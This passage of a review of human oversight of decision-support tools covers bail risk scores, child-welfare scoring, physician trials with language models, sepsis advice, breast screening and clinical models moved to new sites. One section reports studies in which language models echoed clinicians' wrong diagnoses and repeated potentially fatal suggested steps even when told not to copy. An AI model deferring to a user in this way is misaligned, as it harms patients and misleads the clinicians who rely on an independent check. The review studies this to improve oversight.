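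Someone may also have altered the score before the judge saw it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, most of them in Virginia. Officers there who calculate the scores can formally override a recommendation if they explain why in writing. Many also described informal ways of changing the result, which may leave no record. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, even if the job was off the books.

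To save themselves trouble, jail staff apparently reported that some defendants had declined the interview, which could leave those defendants without a risk score. Some judges may then have taken the missing score as a refusal to cooperate. Studies of overrides usually attribute the recommendation to the algorithm and any departure from it to the judge, but in these courts other people had already affected whether the judge received a score.

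### When the score itself is wrong

The best evidence that overseers can catch a faulty score in practice comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely the child is to be later removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

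For part of that time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, for instance by returning zeros for families that had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. That supports the workers' choices, although nobody visited the families whose reports they closed.

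The workers hadn't ignored the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They corrected scores that were too high much less consistently, and the correction was clear only in the top range. They still investigated most of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory.

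These workers did well and most of the mid-Atlantic judges did badly, but the two groups faced different kinds of error. The Allegheny scores were wrong because the software had misread the records, and the workers could open the same records and see the family's history. A pretrial score can be calculated perfectly and still turn out wrong about a particular person, because nobody can predict individual behaviour well. To improve on it, a judge has to be a better forecaster, which is much harder than checking a record.

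De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the result. The workers had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data, and newer staff might not. The screen showed only a score, not the inputs behind it. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records. The study was retrospective and not randomised, so it can't show which of these reasons mattered.

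The direction of an error can also matter in court. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Overrides and racial disparity

A score that treats two groups alike can still widen the gap between them if people override it more often for one group. Green and Chen tested this with 554 American online workers. Each worker estimated, for each of 25 real defendants, the chance that the defendant would commit misconduct if released. A randomly chosen group of workers also saw a risk score. Everyone saw each defendant's race, which the score did not use.

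The researchers measured how far the score moved people's estimates. If people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, the score has moved estimates halfway. When the score was higher than the estimates made without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants who saw the score were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score for black defendants than for white ones. Overall, they did worse than the score, and more confident participants tended to do worse than less confident ones.

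These were lay people, working for small sums and with no defendant in front of them, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular court. Some field studies of judges found a similar pattern. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier work by Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more, which widened the racial gap across the state even where individual judges treated the groups the same. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from a sentencing tool led to longer sentences for black defendants.

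Elsewhere the racial gap did not widen. In Allegheny County, the rate of investigation fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced its tool. In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's errors for either white or non-white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racially unequal effects, but few high-quality studies. To check whether its own judges' overrides differ by race, a court would have to compare override rates among people with the same recommendation and count lenient and harsh overrides separately.

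### What nobody yet knows about overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They also see no sign that judges rely on scores too much. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence faded over time, whereas with automation bias one would usually expect it to grow. Clinicians behaved quite differently in experiments with planted errors. Judges may trust scores less because they never see a correct answer that confirms the score, but no study has tested this.

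The review identifies two gaps that matter most for oversight. Researchers know only a few of the factors that lead judges to override, such as a defendant's age or job, and they don't know why some judges do it so much better than others. It is also unclear whether the effects are modest because advising judges has limited effect or because the tools courts use are simple. In a well-known simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a machine-learning algorithm could cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime, but no court has tried it. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 on the Dane County cases, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. However, that model is now several generations old, and it received only the PSA's inputs.

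### Is prediction the right standard?

Most of these studies evaluate an override by whether it led to more or less misconduct. This measure is easier to defend for bail, because the law in many places limits what a judge may consider. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges had to release most defendants while minimising the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, and could consider other facts only if they affected that risk. In sentencing, a judge may also weigh what the offender deserves, and in child welfare, a worker may close a high-scoring case because a colleague visited the family last week. An override in those fields can be sensible even if the prediction was right.

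Bail judges may still weigh considerations the law doesn't list. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a 20% risk of misconduct and detains a man with no dependants whose risk is 18%. Over many such choices, misconduct will be slightly higher than under the algorithm at the same release rate, and the judge will look less skilled in the study. The judge might reply that jail would have harmed the mother and her children far more than it harmed the man. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. Angelova and colleagues looked for it by repeating their analysis for groups that differed in race, age, education and the severity of the charge. The results were similar across groups, so simple favouritism towards one of them doesn't explain the findings, but other motives of this kind remain possible.

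A risk score also predicts only what will happen if the court does nothing. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of being arrested again if released without conditions. Cash bail would reduce that chance to 10% for the first defendant but wouldn't change it for the second. Their risk scores are identical, but requiring bail could make sense only for the first.

Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would consider how a defendant would behave under each possible decision. It sorts defendants into four types: those who would not offend either way, those whom bail would keep from offending, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail would cause to offend. An ordinary risk score groups the first type with the last, because neither would offend if released. It also groups the second with the third, because both would offend if released, although bail helps only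 with the second. Researchers cannot observe a person's type, because each person receives only one decision, but under certain assumptions they can estimate how well a policy performs across everyone. The paper sets out the framework but does not build a score that a court could use.

The framework requires someone to assign a number to how bad each result would be, including jailing a person who would have done nothing wrong. The calculation therefore accounts for liberty, and people can dispute the number. Equal treatment is harder to include because it depends on how a decision about one person compares with decisions about others. A judge who overrides a score to treat two co-defendants alike may reach a fairer outcome with a less accurate forecast, but would get no credit for the fairness in any of these studies.

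## Which ways of arranging the review help experts?

It is hard to predict which experts will catch an AI's errors, but employers can change how the review works. They can decide whether the expert or the AI judges a case first, what the AI shows the expert, and which cases get the most human attention. Swedish researchers have tested one such arrangement for breast screening in a large randomised trial with real patients. Most evidence on the other arrangements comes from experiments with written cases or stored images, and often there is only one experiment for each arrangement.

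### Who judges the case first

Asking experts for their own answer before they see the AI's should protect them from anchoring on it. A radiologist who has to write "no bleed" before seeing the software's result has to at least look at the scan.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The others answered first, using ordinary reference works, and then gave the AI both the case and their answer. The AI replied with its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, who could then revise the answer.

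Physicians who saw the AI's output before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%. The 3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%.

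The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. Afterward, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. No group revised its answers without AI for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look at the case.

These results don't support making the physician answer first. Neither does the heart-sound study, in which physicians who answered first did worse once the AI had failed completely. But Everett and colleagues did not plant errors. Anchoring on the answer of an AI that is usually right raises the average score, so their trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

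The trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, with the AI's diagnoses shifting toward the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to ignore the physician's answer while forming its own. When a physician answers first, the AI's agreement may therefore reflect the physician's answer rather than an independent assessment.

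Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much damage such echoes can do. They took 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote notes of the kind a clinician might share, and gave the cases and notes to eight language models in 21 configurations. No live clinicians took part. Expert notes, which included the correct diagnosis, raised the share of answers listing that diagnosis by an average of 20 percentage points, though some of that gain was simple copying. Misleading notes, which left the correct diagnosis out, lowered the share by 5 points on average and by 30 points for GPT-4o.

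The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had rated by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, the average configuration repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the wide variation between models is more informative than any single figure.

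Lopez and colleagues found two inexpensive ways to reduce the echo:

- They added a sentence to the notes saying that the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the loss in listing the correct diagnosis and kept the benefit of good notes.
- They ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful steps from the expert notes.

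They also recommend that clinicians who use a model that tends to agree with them get its answer before sharing their own. This keeps the model's answer independent of the clinician's, but the clinician may then anchor on it. Hospital software could avoid both problems by hiding each answer until the other is complete.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Mammograms with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent trial with doctors and a language model.

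### One recommendation or several options

An AI can recommend a specific action to a doctor, list a few options, or only flag what to avoid. Earlier research suggested that less prescriptive advice would make doctors think for themselves and so protect them from poor advice.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. In sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers first compared their AI's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 past patients. The recommendations were associated with better results overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. They then used six complex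 cases in the experiment so that the physicians would often see poor advice.

Each physician made four to six decisions, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments for each patient. They had AI advice for all but one case, and the researchers randomly assigned the form it took. Five sepsis specialists had rated every treatment in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that case. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to select flattering results.

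| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who were shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those who were shown which options to avoid, and far better than they would have done if they had simply followed the AI's advice. No form of advice was significantly better than no advice, although the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077).

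Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician changes a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. For example, if the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the physician might give the fluid but add a vasopressor. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation.

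Physicians who saw a poor recommendation chose a neighbouring treatment in 39% of decisions, compared with 26% for physicians who had not seen it. For good recommendations, the figures were 21% and 49%. Physicians who saw a recommendation also chose exactly what the AI recommended more often than unaided physicians did, by about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. So the single recommendation did not remove automation bias, but many physicians who saw a poor one chose a better neighbouring treatment.

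One physician wrote of feeling that "someone else was watching over me". Seven said the advice had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. Physicians shown several options complained about conflicting suggestions, and many of those told what to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Advice about what to avoid could also mislead physicians, who chose a good treatment only 4% of the time when the AI warned against it, compared with 16% without the warning.

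The adaptation result comes from a secondary analysis of six cases, and it depends on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. If the AI had been wrong by several steps instead of one, moving to a neighbouring treatment would have helped much less. The experiment is stronger evidence for another finding, that a shortlist doesn't automatically make doctors more careful. It also shows that an override log that records only whether the physician followed the advice would count an adapted treatment as an override, even though the advice had shaped it.

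### Explanations

Overseers often ask to see why the AI reached its answer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four groups of experts in psychology and computer science check an AI's grading of student tests and then design the screen they wanted for the task. Insight into the AI's decisions was one of their four main requests. The workshops did not test whether this insight would have helped them find more wrong grades.

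An explanation can help an expert find an error only if it contains something easier to check than the answer itself. Suppose the CT software reports no bleeding and highlights the regions that most influenced its answer. The radiologist learns what the software relied on, but still has to read the whole scan to see whether it missed a bleed. When the explanation is written, the model that made the mistake also writes the justification, and a busy doctor may accept a plausible justification as a reason not to check.

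Everett and colleagues recorded an AI error that was easy to catch. The AI stated that a patient had a fever, but the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual cut-off. One physician pointed this out, and the AI corrected itself. The physician only had to compare one claim with one number, which takes seconds. The call workers in Allegheny County could similarly check a faulty score against the family's records.

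Explanations may also help people learn where an AI tends to fail, though the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests this depends on people finding out which answers were right. Where clinicians can't get that feedback, software could at least make its explanations easier to check, for instance by linking each claim to the test result or note that supports it.

An AI's explanation is especially weak evidence if the physician has already told the AI what they think. Lopez and colleagues warn that a model can repeat a clinician's diagnosis as if it had reached it independently, even when told not to copy. If the diagnosis is wrong, the physician then sees an explanation that supports their mistake.

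### Warnings about single cases

Doctors can't tell which output to check from a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial of 72 physicians with planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, tested a warning about each case. The warning combined an accuracy rating with a traffic light, and the researchers calculated both by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

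Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They had also seen a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the figure. It is also a single trial with written cases, and an average over six cases can't show what physicians do when the warning is wrong.

If a warning system shows a red light on sound AI advice, the physician may override the advice and cause harm. A green light on wrong advice may be worse than no light, because it gives the physician a reason not to check.

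A much larger share of warnings would probably be false in practice than in an experiment with so many planted errors. Suppose a red light marks 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, and the rest get a green light. If half of the outputs are wrong, 89% of the red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, as with the CT software in earlier examples, 1,000 outputs produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false ones, so only 30% are justified. The other 10 wrong outputs get a green light. Doctors might then start to ignore the red lights, as many do with automatic warnings about prescriptions.

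Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch, because the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same errors. A real mistake by ChatGPT might come from a gap or bias in medical texts that all of the models learned from. They could then agree with the mistake and turn the light green. Using models from different companies should reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. A more informative trial would plant some wrong warnings of each kind and report how often physicians resisted them.

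### Referring the uncertain cases

Software can also flag the cases that need more human attention, based on how uncertain it is. Suppose the CT software gives each of 1,000 scans a probability of bleeding, and 50 of its answers are wrong. The hospital shows the software's answer when the probability is below 5% or above 80%, and sends the 150 scans in between to a radiologist without showing the software's answer. If 30 of the 50 errors are among those 150 scans, 15% of the scans contain 60% of the errors.

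The hospital could widen the range to between 2% and 90%. This might refer 300 scans, including 38 that the software got wrong, so the radiologist would read 150 more scans without the software's answer to reach eight more errors. The other 12 errors would not be referred, because the software gives those scans a confident rating, below 2% or above 90%. The method also depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If bleeds turn up in 10% of the scans that the software rates at 2%, the thresholds will refer the wrong scans.

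Developers often test this kind of referral in simulations that assume people decide a referred case as they would without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians treated fictional versions of real patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and the AI scored each condition separately. One group saw every score. For the other group, the AI withheld the wrong scores and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

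The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's score for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong scores kept clinicians from giving unneeded treatment because of them, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. They may have taken a missing score to mean the condition was absent, or they may have focused on the conditions with visible scores. They missed these treatments even though everyone in the group had to confirm that a missing score did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed less affected,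 but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

The experiment gave referral an advantage it would not have in practice, because the researchers already knew which scores were wrong. It is one study with written cases, but its result resembles the finding that the English screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. Software that withholds an answer might therefore need to hide its other answers for that patient too, at least until the clinician has made a first assessment.

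### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence for directing human attention comes from a Swedish trial that changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. European screening programmes normally have two. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading without AI or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

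1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until they switched them on at the end of the reading.
4. The AI flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. The radiologists' instructions were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

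| | AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the small rises in recalls and false alarms were not statistically significant. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found slightly fewer with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the difference could be due to chance. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

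Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, while cancers found at screening rose by about 1.4 per 1,000. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still have helped the women, since many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would be needed to show how much early detection helped.

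The radiologists often overrode the AI, recalling only 39% of the women it had flagged as extra high risk despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. These overrides prevented many false alarms. Their behavior differed sharply from what the experiments with planted errors found, perhaps because the radiologists knew that even a very high score often turned out to be a false alarm.

Sorting may also have helped by making cancer less rare in one part of the workload. Radiologists miss more cancers when they seldom see any. The Swedish researchers showed them the scores to counteract this, hoping they would look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms over low-risk ones. But the trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show which of them produced the gain. It also involved only 16 radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography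 machine.

Non-randomised studies in other countries have found similar benefits. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. It also summarises Danish results in which detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while radiologists' workload fell by a third. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in other ways raised detection by only 4% to 5%. There is therefore good evidence from several countries that AI improves breast screening, but the size of the benefit seems to vary with the software and how radiologists use it. These results don't show that the same arrangement would work for sepsis or bail, where the AI makes different kinds of errors.

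### Time, workload and authority

Even a well-arranged review can fail if experts lack the time to do it properly. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, so a clinic that allows two minutes may not get the same gain.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test.

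Wrong AI advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of the assisted estimates. The time limit did not make this happen more often, but with it the resulting errors were larger and the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Earlier studies in other fields have had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, so this small experiment does not settle the question.

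A heavy workload can also make it ineffective for overseers to check everything. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, each expert had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, or to concentrate on borderline marks, which is a manual version of referring uncertain cases. German radiologists face a similar problem. Double reading requires them to interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Sorting cases can give experts more time for difficult ones, but only if managers don't fill that time with more routine cases.

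The experiments are least informative about authority. Participants could reject the AI's answer without filling in a form, upsetting a supervisor or delaying the next patient, and none of the studies varied whether participants could stop the system altogether. In the field, call workers in Allegheny County closed about a third of the cases labelled for mandatory investigation, even though they needed a supervisor's approval. We don't know how many more they would have closed without that requirement, or whether closing them would have been right.

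Overseers may also need contact with colleagues and developers. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop the judgment to challenge an AI partly by discussing cases with colleagues, and that confident AI output may make them less likely to ask for a second opinion. Banks also thinks overseers need working relationships with the developers who can fix the faults they find. The paper does not test these claims experimentally, but the experts in the workshops also asked for contact with their peers.

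The Swedish trial removed the second reader for most mammograms, but radiologists could still send a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. They did so for 3.8% of women with AI support and 3.7% without it. The trial did not test the sorting without these meetings, so a hospital that drops them can't rely on its results.

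## How can a system be shown to work at a new site and for different groups?

The Swedish screening trial tested one AI product on one make of mammography machine. A hospital elsewhere can buy the same product and get different results, because it has different patients, machines and routines. Its radiologists would then be reviewing the output of software whose error rate at that hospital is unknown, and whether their review helps depends partly on that rate.

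External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or people not included in its development data. Models often do worse on such data than on their developers' own data. A common reason is dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in practice.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the failure of clinical models at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on data from elsewhere. The paper defines a site as a place at a particular time, so a hospital can become a new site for its own software within a few years.

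### Why accuracy changes between places

Some failures come from mistakes in development. A model may overfit, meaning it learns coincidences in its training data that don't recur elsewhere. The training records may also contain clues that won't be available when a hospital uses the model. For example, a sepsis model trained on records that include the first dose of antibiotics learns to recognise patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. It will look accurate in testing but give little warning on the ward.

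Hospitals can also differ in the names they use and in what those names mean. Their laboratories may file the same blood test under different codes or report it in different units, which can cause the software to treat a normal result as abnormal.

A subtler mistake is to use a model for a question that its developers did not train it on. In 1997, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with usual hospital care. They wanted to know which patients could safely go home, and they stated their assumption that the two questions would have similar answers for low-risk patients. But patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model correctly predicted that they would do well in hospital, but sending them home on that basis could have killed some of them.

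Other differences remain however careful the developer is. Diet, genetics and medication vary from place to place, and so does the prevalence of the diseases they cause. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order and when. Doctors order many tests because they suspect something, so the existence of a result is itself informative, and how informative it is depends on local habits. A powerful model can learn to use details such as which machine took a chest X-ray or whether a doctor ordered a blood test at a weekend. Even if those patterns are reliable in one hospital, they may be misleading in another.

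Lasko and colleagues consider it acceptable for a model to use such patterns, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. Developers can try to remove them, for example by training on data from several hospitals and keeping only the patterns that hold in all of them, but this may also make the model much less accurate. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how many failures come from mistakes and how many from real differences between sites. A hospital whose new software performs worse than expected therefore can't assume that better engineering would fix it.

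### Ranking people and predicting their risk

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a person with the condition scores higher than a person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Reviewers used the same comparison of pairs to assess pretrial tools. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, about 30 of them develop it.

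A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give them the wrong risks. Suppose developers build a sepsis model at a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, and sell it to one where only 2% do. If septic patients look the same in both hospitals, and so do the others, the model ranks patients equally well in both. But a patient with a predicted risk of 30% at the second hospital has a true risk of only about 7%, because the odds of sepsis there are less than a fifth of those at the first. A model that gave every patient at the second hospital a 2% risk would be well calibrated, since it would be right on average, but it would be useless because it couldn't tell any two patients apart.

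Prevalence also changes how likely an alarm is to be correct, just as the AI's error rate did for the red warning light. Suppose the software raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each hospital.

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
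| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

A doctor who moved from the first hospital to the second and kept the same trust in the alarms would treat many people unnecessarily.

According to Lasko and colleagues, differences in prevalence are easy to correct for, at least in simple models. The second hospital can scale the predicted risks down to match its own patients. That corrects the calibration but doesn't improve the ranking, so the hospital can still reduce false alarms only by missing more cases.

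### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the cut-off examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right.

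Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

Later studies confirmed that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites came from a single study, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends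 on hospital factors*.

Performance doesn't always drop much at a new site, though. Epic's tool for predicting which inpatients will deteriorate had an average AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 from the company's own three sites.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found that it performed better than the first at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

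| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The most practical result in the table is the difference in cut-offs between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and its doctors would have seen nothing on the screen to explain why. The system had a higher specificity at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth developed sepsis, because sepsis was much less prevalent there.

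The model did better where more of the sepsis began before patients reached hospital, and worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients. Laboratory routines also mattered, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If these patients are counted as missed, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%, although an alert might have come too late to help many of the excluded patients.

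These AUROCs count each visit once, but nurses and doctors receive repeated alerts, many of them long before sepsis develops. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before launch, so the study tested it on new patients at hospitals that had already contributed data. This is an easier test than full external validation, and it doesn't show how well the untuned model would work at a hospital without the staff or data to tune it.

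### When the operator supplies the image

In ultrasound, the person holding the probe chooses the images that the AI analyses. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had 20 operators in Copenhagen scan the same five patients. The operators ranged from medical students to senior registrars who used ultrasound every week. Each one chose an image of the patient's nodule, and an AI program called S-Detect classified the nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant. The AI was right 71% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

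With only five patients, a score of 40% means two right answers and 100% means five, so part of that spread is luck. The AI was right in at least 90% of scans for three of the patients, 55% for the fourth, and only 15% for the fifth, the only one with cancer. If all 20 operators had those same chances of a right answer, we would still expect one or two to score 100% and about one to score 40%.

The trial shows that the AI can classify the same nodule as benign or malignant depending on the image it receives. Earlier studies of S-Detect couldn't detect this problem because they used images that very experienced operators had taken and selected. The trial doesn't show that some operators reliably get better results from the AI, and the operators' experience made no significant difference.

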